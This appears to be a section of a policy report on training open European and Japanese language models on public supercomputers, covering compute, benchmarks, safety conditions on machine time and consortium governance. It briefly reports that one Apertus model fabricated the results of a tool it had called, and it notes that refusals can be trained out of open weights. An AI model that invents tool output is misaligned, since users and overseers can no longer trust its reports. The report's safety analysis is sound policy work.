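Even a healthy run can slow down when other jobs send data over the same network. Raffi and colleagues measured this with a benchmark that sends the same messages as a training run but replaces the calculations with timed pauses. They ran it on Alps, LUMI, Leonardo and JUPITER, alone and alongside other jobs.

On JUPITER, other jobs slowed a simulated run of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by about 15% on average. Placing its nodes in groups of four on the same network switch reduced the slowdown to 5%. The largest average slowdown was 65%, on Leonardo, for a mixture-of-experts run on about a thousand GPUs that the scheduler had scattered across more than ten sections of the network. LUMI showed no significant slowdown for runs that combined several kinds of parallelism, and Alps showed very little.

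These results probably overstate the problem for real training. In one comparison on a LUMI node, real software took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark, so real runs spend more time calculating between messages. Still, careful placement requires very little from a centre, and a 10% gain in speed on a run of 6 million GPU-hours would save several hundred thousand GPU-hours.

### What centres have changed

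For Apertus, CSCS created a separate queue for large jobs, with spare nodes to replace broken ones, and raised the time limit to 48 hours. Each job also queued the next one, so training could resume without anyone submitting a new job. These changes address two of Martins's complaints about MareNostrum 5, but other scientists can't use the spare nodes.

CSCS also lets AI teams bring their software in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. Containers let a team use recent AI software on a system that updates slowly. The program still depends on the machine's drivers and network, so system updates can affect it. After one update disrupted early work on Apertus 1.5, the team moved some of the network software into its own container to reduce the effect of later updates.

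CSCS now offers all its users a short test that checks a job's nodes and the connections between them before the job starts. CSCS engineers have also become quicker at finding faults. When Apertus 1.5 slowed about tenfold on 256 nodes, but only after restarting from a checkpoint, they could draw on their work on a similar problem in the first run. They then added the solution to the shared software and documented it publicly, so other teams can use it without a CSCS engineer on their project.

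OpenEuroLLM faces a different problem because its computing time is spread over several centres. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes software for training and testing models on different European machines, and shared copies of datasets on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum. Some work is easy to divide between machines. Work on *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of training text translated into 36 languages, used all three of those machines and Norway's national system.

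Some centres are also starting to offer services that resemble a commercial cloud. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes one on Alps that runs trained models to answer users' requests. Its control software runs outside the supercomputer, so the service keeps its settings and queued requests while Alps is down for maintenance. The service had no unplanned downtime between its launch in September 2025 and the paper's publication, though its load was light, at about 3.5 million tokens over two days in March for the two Apertus models combined.

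Martins would rather leave this kind of service to commercial clouds and keep supercomputers for training. That seems right for products with many users, which need chips available at all hours. But a small service on the same machine is more convenient for researchers testing a model they have just trained, and it takes few chips away from the next training run.

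## Which models have come out, and how good are they?

Developers have trained several sizeable open models on public supercomputers. In the table, (p) marks a figure the developers published, (c) marks one calculated with the usual formulas, and a dash marks a missing figure. The calculated GPU-hours assume that chips ran at about 30% of their peak speed, except for Poro, where the figure is about 18%.

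| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 176 billion (p) | 366 billion (p) | 1.1 million (p) | 3.9 × 10^23 (c) | Weights and code, Responsible AI License |
| Poro 34B | LUMI | 34 billion (p) | 1 trillion (p) | 0.8 million (c) | 2 × 10^23 (c) | Weights, scripts and data, open licences |
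| Apertus 70B | Alps | 70 billion (p) | 15 trillion (p) | 6 million (p) | 6.7 × 10^24 (p) | Weights, checkpoints, data and code, Apache 2.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps | 70 billion (p) | 2 trillion more (p) | 1.5 million more (p) | 8.4 × 10^23 more (c) | As for Apertus 70B |
| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5 | 22.6 billion (p) | 4 trillion (p) | 0.5 million (c) | 5.4 × 10^23 (c) | Weights, web data, tuning data and code |
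| TildeOpen | LUMI and JUPITER | 30 billion (p) | – | – | – | Weights |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | ABCI 3.0 | 8.6 billion (p) | 11.7 trillion (p) | 0.6 million (c) | 6 × 10^23 (c) | Weights, nearly all data and recipe, Apache 2.0 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | ABCI 3.0 | 32 billion, 3.8 billion active (p) | 11.7 trillion (p) | 0.3 million (c) | 2.7 × 10^23 (c) | As for LLM-jp-4 8B |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | Leonardo | 9.1 billion (p) | 10 trillion (p) | 1.6 million (c) | 5.5 × 10^23 (c) | Weights, checkpoints, code, logs and most data, Apache 2.0 |

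The first Apertus took more than ten times as much compute as any other project's model for which the table gives a figure. For version 1.5, the developers continued training the first version instead of starting again, which added only about an eighth to the total. But EPFL says the whole 1.5 project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, of which the main training of both model sizes used about 2 million.

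*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) sorts every dataset by what its licence allows. The licences for a small part of the Japanese data, two collections with about 38 billion tokens in total, allow the team to train public models on the text but not to redistribute it.

### The promised European models

In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters by the summer. The model, named Prelude, came out on 2 December with 9 billion parameters, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). It wasn't quite fully open at launch because the data for the last phase of training were still missing.

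Prelude is a base model, so it can continue a text but has not been trained to answer questions or hold a conversation. In *Prelude 9B*, OpenEuroLLM promises a chat version within weeks. It describes the model's multilingual results as among the strongest of the open models compared, and its English results as broadly competitive with fully open models of similar size. Outside groups have had only a few days to check these results.

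OpenEuroLLM has also started on a 32-billion-parameter model. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 6 million GPU-hours on Leonardo's chips at 30% of peak. That is more than half of the consortium's strategic award, which also has to cover experiments. Jan Hajič, who coordinates the project, said in March that finding enough computing time for the final models was still a significant challenge.

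EUROPA won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge only in June and doesn't appear to have released a model as of early December 2026. Domyn is working on EUROPA with Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, as Petryszyn (2026) reports in *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*.

### Apertus against models of its size

EPFL ran the same tests on Apertus 1.5 and other open models. OLMo and EuroLLM are fully open, while Llama, Qwen and Gemma are open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

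| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | EuroLLM-22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 69.0 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 52.9 | 65.3 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 51.6 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
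| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 66.5 | 65.0 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 66.3 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus follows instructions about as well as the company models but is weaker on knowledge, maths and programming. It gets about two and a half times as many MMLU questions wrong as Gemma, which has less than half as many parameters and is therefore cheaper to run. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, Apertus does only a little better than guessing. It scores lower than all three company models even on questions about Switzerland.

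Llama 3.3 has as many parameters as Apertus, and Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the two models took similar amounts of compute, and compute doesn't explain the gap between them. The Apertus team's data choices may have hurt its performance. The team left out material with restrictive licences and websites that had opted out of AI training, even when older collections included those sites. It also spread the training over more than a thousand languages. Full openness alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since K2-V2, another fully open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 88.1 on MMLU.

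The real gap is probably wider than the table shows. EPFL tested every model with extended reasoning switched off, so none could work through a problem at length before answering. This puts models designed to reason that way at a disadvantage. With reasoning switched on, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 28% on AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, while OLMo 3.1 scored 80%.

The developers also used many of these benchmarks to guide their work on Apertus. During the later stages of tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model's average rose by 9 points on the benchmarks they had consulted, but by only about 3 on six they had set aside. The gap is a reason to expect smaller gains in ordinary use, but it doesn't prove overfitting, since the two sets cover different skills.

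The smaller version, Apertus 1.5 8B, compares better. It scored 87.1 on IFEval, against 84.3 for Qwen3.5 9B, and also led on two other instruction-following tests. But Qwen scored much higher on MMLU, 83.7 to 70.5.

Factual errors are a more serious problem for anyone using Apertus as a source of information. On short factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter version gave a wrong answer about 60% of the time and a correct one 23% of the time, slightly worse than its predecessor. It was much better than its predecessor at recognising questions about things that don't exist.

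Outsiders found other faults. A month before the release, 15 organisations tested whether the model was ready for use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger version sometimes called an outside tool and then made up the tool's answer. OnPrem.ai traced this to a wrong setting and confirmed before the release that it was fixed. Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that the first Apertus reproduced the biases of large commercial systems. Publishing the training data makes it easier to look for the source of a bias, but does not remove the bias.

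### European languages

The University of Edinburgh, one of EuroLLM's partners, described EuroLLM-22B at its launch in December 2025 as competitive with or better than models of similar size on multilingual tasks. EPFL, an outside tester but one with its own model, Apertus, compared the base models on six multilingual tests. EuroLLM averaged 49.3, Apertus 1.5 70B 52.3, Qwen3.5 27B 53.6, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 48.0. On these tests, the university's description holds against Nemotron but not against Qwen, both recent company models.

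EuroLLM scored low on Global-MMLU partly because the test includes African and Asian languages that EuroLLM wasn't built for. With about a twelfth of the compute used for the first Apertus 70B, it came within about a point of that model on MMLU and beat it by 10 points on MATH and 6 on IFEval. A group with a modest allocation can evidently make up for much of its lack of compute through its choice of data and later tuning.

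Apertus also comes closest to Qwen on the six multilingual tests, which mostly check whether a model can follow a text and draw simple conclusions from it. It falls further behind on tests that also require knowledge, such as Global-MMLU.

Apertus's coverage of very small languages remains uncertain. EPFL acknowledges that the instruction and reasoning data come from only a few dozen languages, and that nobody has evaluated quality in the other languages. In speech tests, Apertus 1.5 8B made fewer errors transcribing Polish than three specialised audio models, but its error rate was still 44%, which is too high for most uses.

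The best evidence that a public model can serve neglected languages better comes from TildeOpen, which covers 34 European languages. Its developers alternated between training on languages in equal shares and in their natural proportions, to give the smaller ones more weight. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) reports that human evaluators found up to ten times fewer linguistic errors in its output than in that of leading alternatives, with the largest gains in Baltic, Finno-Ugric and Slavic languages. Tenfold is the best case, and correct grammar doesn't make a text accurate. Still, tests like MMLU don't measure these errors, which would matter a great deal to a Latvian or Estonian office that needs to publish what a model writes.

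### LLM-jp-4 and GPT-4o

NII's main claim for LLM-jp-4 is that the 32B-A3B version scored 7.82 on Japanese MT-Bench, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on topics such as writing, reasoning and maths. Another language model, in this case GPT-5.4, grades each answer from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs.

The comparison uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was about 20 months old when LLM-jp-4 came out. LLM-jp-4 also reasons before it answers, unlike GPT-4o. In the same paper, GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scores between 8.87 and 8.98. A model may score its own answers too highly, but if those scores are roughly right, LLM-jp-4 trails GPT-5.4 by about twice its lead over GPT-4o.

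The paper also reports a less well-known result that favors GPT-4o. On 400 Japanese questions written by people, GPT-4o averaged 4.07 out of 5 and LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B averaged 3.61. LLM-jp-4 is therefore not better than GPT-4o on every test of Japanese.

The model scored 0.605 on a large collection of Japanese tests with fixed answers. This is about the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (0.608) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b (0.604), and about twice the score of LLM-jp's previous flagship (0.307). In English it scored 0.650, behind Qwen3-8B (0.714) and gpt-oss-20b (0.704). Matching decent small models from 2025 is a good result for a university-led project, particularly for a model with only 3.8 billion active parameters.

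### How far behind are they?

Even the largest public model was trained with far less compute than companies were using in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B took six times as much compute as Apertus and about 150 times as much as LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B. Companies rarely publish the compute of their newest closed models, but their clusters have grown a great deal since 2024.

Public models score close to open-weight models of their size in following instructions and reading several languages, but far behind them in science, maths and programming. The comparisons with Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 understate the gap with the best models at the end of 2026, because companies have released stronger ones since then. A public model trained on the scale of Apertus has no realistic chance of closing that gap.

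Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026). He said it aims to give organisations a transparent model they can trust and build on. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the project needs users who value those qualities enough to accept a weaker model.

### Who uses them?

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, but weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems can download the same model many times and one download can serve thousands of people.

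Some of the known deployments are more informative. CSCS lists three:

- The canton of Ticino runs an internal translation service on Apertus, so it doesn't have to send sensitive documents to a commercial provider.
- Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.
- EPFL researchers used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models.

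Only MeditronFO clearly needs a fully open model. Ticino could keep its documents private by running any open-weight model, including a stronger one, on its own computers. Bajour could do the same, although its editor Samuel Hufschmid says it chose Apertus partly for transparency: "we know what we're building on".

Companies have taken some interest too. Five commercial providers were running Apertus 1.5 70B by September 2026, when EPFL compared their speed. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, passes voluntary feedback from users of its Lumo assistant to the Apertus researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This could help the researchers, because university projects get far fewer conversations with users than commercial chatbot companies do.

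The scale of use is harder to establish. For the launch month of the first Apertus, Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced 115,000 GPU-hours for running the model, enough to run about 160 GPUs continuously. But this figure is the capacity set aside, not the amount used. The light load on CSCS's own service in March 2026 suggests that demand among Swiss researchers was still small.

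### Train from scratch or adapt?

The main argument against training from scratch is that it is usually much cheaper to adapt a good open-weight model. Suppose a group takes Qwen3.5 27B and trains it on another 100 billion tokens in its own language:

6 × 27 billion × 100 billion = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a four-hundredth of what Apertus took. At Apertus's speed per chip, it would need roughly 15,000 GPU-hours, well within the limit of EuroHPC's Fast Lane. The group would also start with a model that already contains far more knowledge than Apertus. Some projects have used very little hardware. *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024) describes two models adapted from Meta's Llama 2 on eight H100 chips.

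TildeOpen's results suggest that the leading models still write small languages badly, but they don't show that training from scratch is the best remedy. Testing that would require comparing TildeOpen with a strong open-weight model given extra training on the same languages, ideally with the same total compute. The test would use much less compute than training another large model, and funders could reasonably ask for it before they award several million GPU-hours.

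Data and licences are stronger reasons to train from scratch. As with the Swallow models, nobody can check all the data behind an adapted version of Qwen or Llama. Liu and colleagues also wanted to avoid conditions in company licences, such as Llama's naming rules and its extra terms for products with very many users. They rebuilt an existing collection of educational web pages because its makers had used Llama to select the pages. Other developers can use the new version without worrying about Meta's terms. Sorting the 24.5 billion documents again took 128 chips about a day and a half, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours.

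However, a model trained from scratch can still depend on the companies' models. LLM-jp used Alibaba's Qwen to grade sample pages for that collection, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write most of the answers used to train LLM-jp-4 to hold a conversation. Both models' licences allow this, but nobody outside those companies knows what data the models were trained on. Apertus 1.5's answers sometimes name another company as its maker, especially in smaller languages. EPFL found nothing in its tuning data that would teach the model this directly, and suspects the cause is text written by other models, either from the web or in the reasoning examples it used. Published data let outsiders trace such an influence to the text that another model wrote, but not to the data that model was trained on.

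Training from scratch also produces knowledge and skills that adaptation doesn't. To choose the mix of data for LLM-jp-4, the team trained 13 trial models on 400 billion tokens each, using about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, almost as much as the finished 32B-A3B model took. The team published what it learned, so other groups don't have to repeat all of that work. EPFL names more than 100 people who worked on Apertus 1.5, many of them at universities, and few other public projects would give them experience of training on thousands of chips. Researchers can also use the intermediate checkpoints to study when a model develops a particular behaviour, which they can't do when a company publishes only the final weights.

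If companies stop publishing their weights, groups could keep adapting the models they have already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind. A country with a team that can train its own model would have somewhere to start. Funding a few such teams across Europe and one or two in Japan seems an acceptable price for that insurance.

For most groups that need a good model in a particular language or field, adapting a strong open-weight model looks like a better use of public computing time than training one from scratch. Training from scratch makes sense for a small number of fully open models that many others can study and build on. Europe probably has too many such projects for the computing time available. Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM all aim to cover most of the same languages. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM already share some work on data, and a joint flagship model could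 use the computing time they now divide between separate training runs.

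## Are safety conditions attached to the machine time?

Public machine time in Europe comes with few safety conditions, which here means duties concerning dangerous capabilities, misuse, testing or release. The European calls and user rules compared below limit some kinds of misuse, but none directly requires developers to test a model, before publishing it, for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

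### What the rules cover

Safety isn't a scoring criterion in EuroHPC's AI calls, so a team gains no advantage by planning thorough safety tests. EuroHPC does describe the calls as support for "ethical" AI. EuroHPC JU (2025) used the word for a call aimed particularly at foundation models, and the newer AI for Science call has the same emphasis.

According to EuroHPC JU, AI Factory users generally have to contribute to dissemination events and submit a final report after the award. Under the 2024 AI call, the report covered the project's results and the team's experience using the machine. A developer could publish a model's weights long before the report was due, so the report couldn't work as a check on release.

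The hosting centres add their own rules. CINECA (2024), which runs Leonardo, bans illegal activity, any use the EU AI Act doesn't allow, and the use of data in breach of copyright or a licence. Users need written permission before they load personal data, and must immediately report a security breach or misuse of the machine. CINECA can withdraw access after a serious violation.

These rules mainly protect the machine, its other users and people's data. Suppose a team trains a model on Leonardo, CINECA's supercomputer, publishes it, and later learns that criminals are using it to write malware. The criminals are running the model on their own computers, so the duty to report misuse of Leonardo doesn't apply. Withdrawing the team's access wouldn't stop them, because the training is over.

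At LRZ, a German national centre near Munich, the *Principal Investigator’s Agreement for Access to HPC resources* (2022) requires project leaders to guarantee that they won't use the machine for research on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, missiles or equipment for intercepting communications, among other topics. They also have to tell the centre if their research topic changes. These terms would rule out a project to build a weapons model, but they do much less to restrict a general language model, whose developers may have no interest in weapons but whose training data can include a lot of biology and computer security.

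The table compares these documents with the public announcements of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. "Not found" means the document has no such rule, though separate terms or contracts may add one.

| Condition | EuroHPC AI call (2024–25) | Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Leonardo's user rules (2024) | German centre's agreement (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | No military use of results | Not found | Not found | No weapons or missile research |
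| Export control | Not found | Not found | Centre may restrict citizens of certain countries | Export and embargo rules apply |
| Ethics or human-subjects review | "Ethical" AI is an aim, but no separate review found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Data protection | Not found | Not found | Written permission for personal data | Not found |
| Legal compliance | Not found | AI Act | All applicable law, including the AI Act | Export and embargo law |
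| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Not found | Only if the AI Act requires them | Not found | Not found |
| Review before release of weights | Not found | Not found, and weights must be open | Not found | Not found |
| Incident reporting | Technical problems that prevent use of the award | Not found | Security breaches and misuse of the machine | Not found |
| Final report | Within three months | Not found | Not found | Not found |

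The gap under data protection for EuroHPC is less serious than it looks. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the law that governs EuroHPC, requires EuroHPC's contracts with hosting centres to cover the protection of personal data, private communications and trade secrets. EU law does not similarly require those contracts to cover the capabilities of the models that users train.

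The table leaves out Japan and the United States, where the full user agreements may contain conditions that don't appear in the calls and guides. Most of the known rules there don't concern safety, such as ABCI's annual report and NAIRR's openness requirement, although JHPCN, the network of Japanese university centres, accepts only projects with peaceful purposes. It is therefore unclear whether a Japanese or US centre would ask for a safety test before a large training run.

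### The military-use clause

EuroHPC has loosened its position on military use over time. The 2021 regulation provided that use of its supercomputers "shall focus on civilian applications", and the access rules limited paid commercial use to civilian applications only, according to slides from EuroHPC JU (2021). Even then, the regulation allowed the EU to request direct access to the machines for cases it considered essential to its security and defence.

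The 2024 AI call was stricter, requiring every applicant to promise not to use the project's results for military purposes. A year later, a EuroHPC presentation (Datsikas, 2025) listed defence among the fields that AI Factories cover, alongside health, energy and finance. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) replaced the paragraph on use of the machines with a version that leaves out the phrase about civilian applications.

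The amendment removed a general principle but didn't prohibit individual calls from setting stricter terms. A project that made the promise in 2024 presumably still has to keep it. Newer projects are bound by it only if their own call requires it.

A more basic weakness is that the promise binds only the applicant. Once a model's weights are public under a licence such as Apache 2.0, any army can download them. A developer could instead choose a licence that forbids military use, but this would restrict what users can do with the model and would be hard to enforce against a foreign military. The clause is therefore much better suited to projects that keep their results private than to those that publish everything.

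### What if an open model turns out to be dangerous?

EuroHPC's ordinary rules encourage publication but don't require developers to release model weights. The 2021 regulation requires most users to take an "open science" approach to sharing what they learn, with an exception for small companies working on private innovation. According to a University of Stuttgart guide, teams with Regular or Extreme Scale awards must publish their results in the scientific literature. A team that found a serious risk could meet that requirement with a paper about its model and keep the weights private.

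The Frontier AI Grand Challenge leaves less room, because CINECA requires the same model to comply with the AI Act and have open weights. A developer can easily meet both requirements for most models. Meeting both could be harder if EUROPA, the winning consortium, finished its model and found in final tests that it gave much better help with making a dangerous pathogen than any model already available.

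EUROPA could train the model to refuse such requests. This takes little computing, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. It could instead remove the dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This is harder to undo, but it could take most of the machine time again, and the award lasts only a year. A third option is to keep the weights on its own servers and let people send questions to the model. EUROPA could then block dangerous requests, but it would break the condition on open weights.

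EUROPA would have to choose before release, because a developer can take down a download page but can't delete the copies people already have.

The public announcements of the challenge contain no rule for this situation. The January 2026 amendment, which covers competitions that give free machine time to open frontier models, requires that such models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities, researchers and businesses across Europe, with no exception for a dangerous model. However, "widely available" doesn't have to mean that anyone can download the weights. Access through a server, or downloads for institutions the developer has checked, might satisfy the regulation, though not the challenge's own condition.

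If the AI Act required EUROPA to reduce a serious risk, that duty would probably take priority over a condition of the competition. The winner's contract may also cover this case. Without a clear clause, the consortium would have to start a dispute with its funder just when people were expecting a release.

The AI Act might not require the tests. Its heavier duties, which include testing for serious risks, apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. JUPITER's share of the prize, 5.3 million GPU-hours, would provide about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed Apertus reached, roughly half the threshold. The other EuroHPC machines could add more, and the Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold. But a model that the EU itself calls "frontier" could be trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and then the challenge's requirement to follow the AI Act wouldn't automatically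 lead to a test for dangerous capabilities.

The same problem is easier to solve in Japan, because ABCI and GENIAC don't require developers to release their models. A developer that found a serious risk could keep the weights private. NAIRR's openness rule could conflict with this if it covers weights. A funder that wants open models can still let developers withhold those that pose a serious risk if it writes the exception in advance, as it would for a model trained on patients' records.

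### What developers do without being told

Developers of public models take some precautions on their own. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered toxic text and personal information out of the training data. They also changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat passages from its data word for word.

LLM-jp has published AnswerCarefully, a dataset for training and testing models on Japanese questions that need a careful answer. The dataset is listed on LLM-jp's *Release* page, where LLM-jp also asks, but does not require, users of the models to follow a Japanese government guideline on appropriate AI use from December 2025. It leaves users responsible for how they use the models.

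LLM-jp has been more restrictive with some of its older models. It releases five versions of its 172-billion-parameter model, including the base model and two test versions, only to people whose requests it approves, and it limits redistribution and certain uses. These restrictions may have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities, but they show that a publicly supported project can release weights without giving them to everyone at once. The restrictions still depend on approved users keeping to the terms, because nothing physically stops them from sharing the files.

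Training on careful answers mainly affects which requests a model will answer, and a developer can measure the effect by sending it harmful requests and counting refusals. That test is useful for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. For an open-weight model, developers also need to know what the model can do after someone has removed the refusals, because a model that originally declined every harmful request could then be very helpful to an attacker.

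Filtering the training data addresses capability more directly, since a model is unlikely to give expert help on a subject that barely appears in its data. Removing toxic language doesn't achieve this, because a dangerous laboratory manual may contain none. Fully open models have an advantage here because outsiders can search the published data for dangerous technical material instead of trusting the developer's description. Someone with bad intentions can still collect the missing material and continue the training, but that takes more skill and effort than asking the model a question.

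### Proposals for conditional access

One approach is to review a project's risks before awarding the time. The task force that planned NAIRR proposed an ethics review in its 2023 final report. Stanford University has tried something similar with its Ethics and Society Review, in which applicants for certain internal grants describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel must review the statement before they get the money. Ordinary human-subjects review has the narrower purpose of protecting the people who take part in a study.

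An early review takes little effort and can change a project while changes are still easy. For example, a team might decide to leave detailed virology papers out of its training data. But a panel can't test a model that hasn't been trained yet, and applications to train general language models probably look much alike whether or not the finished models turn out to be dangerous.

Another proposal is to allow release only after the developer has shown that the model is safe enough. The timing is right, but the standard of proof is hard to define because no set of tests can show that a model is harmless in every situation. A practical version would remove refusals from the new model and the strongest open-weight models already available, then test whether the new model gives substantially more help with dangerous tasks.

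Such tests would use only a small part of the machine time in a large award. One per cent of 6 million GPU-hours is 60,000, enough to run 64 chips for 39 days. With one copy on each four-chip node, those chips could run 16 copies of a model the size of Apertus 70B at once. Finding people who know enough about biology or hacking to write good tests and judge the answers would be harder. Few university groups have such people, so it would make sense for several projects to share a testing team.

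*Compute for Good*, a report with recommendations for EuroHPC, proposes giving the EU's AI Office its own computing fund, partly for evaluating frontier systems. It also recommends lowering the minimum amount of computing that AI projects must request, so that more groups working on trustworthy AI can apply. In 2023, Britain promised its AI Safety Institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, the country's public computing resource for AI. These measures help people test models but don't require developers to submit their models for testing.

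### Are conditions worth the trouble?

A safety condition on the public models released so far would probably have prevented little harm. Apertus 1.5 is much weaker in science than Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, so someone looking for help with a dangerous project would choose Gemma. The important factor in a release decision is marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond that of the models people can already get.

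This argument depends on public models staying behind, but not all of them are meant to. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes the aim of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge as a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. The argument also barely covers specialised models. A model trained on genes and proteins could add a serious biological risk even if it were useless for general questions.

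A full safety review would defeat the purpose of a quick access mode like Fast Lane, so delay is a reasonable objection for small projects. Extreme Scale applications already take six months, so a panel could review the safety plan in that time without adding delay. Developers could also start testing intermediate versions of a model while the main training is running.

However, the size of an award is a poor guide to risk on its own. Adapting a strong open-weight model takes little machine time, and in a sensitive field the result could be more dangerous than a much larger general model trained from scratch. Application forms for small awards could include a question about whether the project involves subjects such as pathogens or hacking, and only projects whose applicants answer yes would need closer review.

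Researchers may worry that safety conditions would let officials decide which subjects they can study. The German agreement addresses this by stating that its restrictions don't affect the constitutional freedom of generally accessible basic research. Badly drafted conditions could also block safety work. The NAIRR project that tested whether attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code would look suspicious to a reviewer who only searched for forbidden topics. Reviewers would need to consider why a team is doing the work and how it will handle the results.

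A limited condition seems justified for the largest awards and for projects in sensitive fields. Developers would test the model before releasing the weights, and would have a written right to delay or restrict the release if they found a substantial new danger. Most teams would lose very little time or computing. EuroHPC could probably introduce this without new legislation, because the 2021 regulation already allows its governing board to set specific access conditions for different types of users and applications.

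## Who governs a model built by a consortium, and who answers for it?

A rule requiring developers to test a model before release only works if an identifiable body has to do the testing and can stop the release. For a company's model, that body is the company. But consortia of universities, firms and computing centres build many of the models trained on public supercomputers, and some of these consortia are not legal entities.

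The table compares five projects. Most of the agreements between partners aren't public, so "probably" marks an inference from how a project is set up.

| Project | Who decides on data, design and release | Who owns the weights | Who maintains them after the grant | Who can withdraw a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience (BLOOM) | Volunteer working groups, with Hugging Face coordinating | No single owner | No standing team | Probably Hugging Face, which hosts the files |
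| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | A committee of two universities, and three project leads | Probably ETH Zurich and EPFL | The Swiss National AI Institute | The same institute |
| OpenEuroLLM (Prelude) | About 20 partners under a coordinator | Probably the partners that made them | No successor announced | Probably the coordinator |
| LLM-jp | Working groups and NII | Probably NII | NII | NII |
| EUROPA | A consortium under the company Domyn | Not public | Probably Domyn | Probably Domyn |

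### BigScience's charter and licence

BigScience ran as a long research workshop and was never a company or a formal consortium. Le Scao and colleagues describe 30 working groups, each with chairs who organised one part of the project, such as finding data or evaluating the model. Volunteers could join as many groups as they liked.

BigScience wrote an ethical charter early on because it involved hundreds of people who had no contract between them and needed common rules. The charter's values included inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. It was a moral commitment and could not be enforced in court.

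The licence turned some of the charter's values into legal terms for users. Anyone can use BLOOM free of charge, but 13 restrictions apply. Users may not, for example, use it to give medical advice, or publish its text without making clear that a machine wrote it. Anyone who distributes an adapted version must include the same restrictions. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of these restrictions.

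To enforce BLOOM's use restrictions, someone with rights in the model would have to find a violation and be willing to go to court. BigScience couldn't do this because it wasn't a legal person. Hugging Face or one of the universities might have a claim, but none of them had taken on policing BLOOM's users. Apertus, LLM-jp-4 and Prelude all use the Apache 2.0 license, so their developers gave up the power to forbid particular uses, though such bans would have been hard to enforce anyway.

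### Universities, institutes and companies

ETH Zurich and EPFL put a joint institute in charge of their model. According to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, they founded the Swiss National AI Institute with the approval of both universities' executive boards, and it runs the Swiss AI Initiative. A steering committee sets the initiative's direction and allocates its resources. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* lists three voting members from each university, so neither can outvote the other. CSCS, which supplied the computing time, is a non-voting observer.

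According to the Swiss AI Initiative, the committee also appoints the scientific leads for each research area. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL lead the Apertus project with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. In its announcement, the ETH Board promises open-source models "whenever possible", which leaves room to withhold a dangerous one. EUROPA has less freedom to withhold a model because its prize requires open weights.

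The Swiss project also has a charter, but it covers the model's behaviour rather than the researchers'. The team uses several open-weight models from other developers to judge Apertus's answers against the charter, then trains Apertus on those judgements without direct human feedback (Schlag, 2026, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*). The charter sets out the team's own view of how AI should behave. The public can read it but has no formal say in it.

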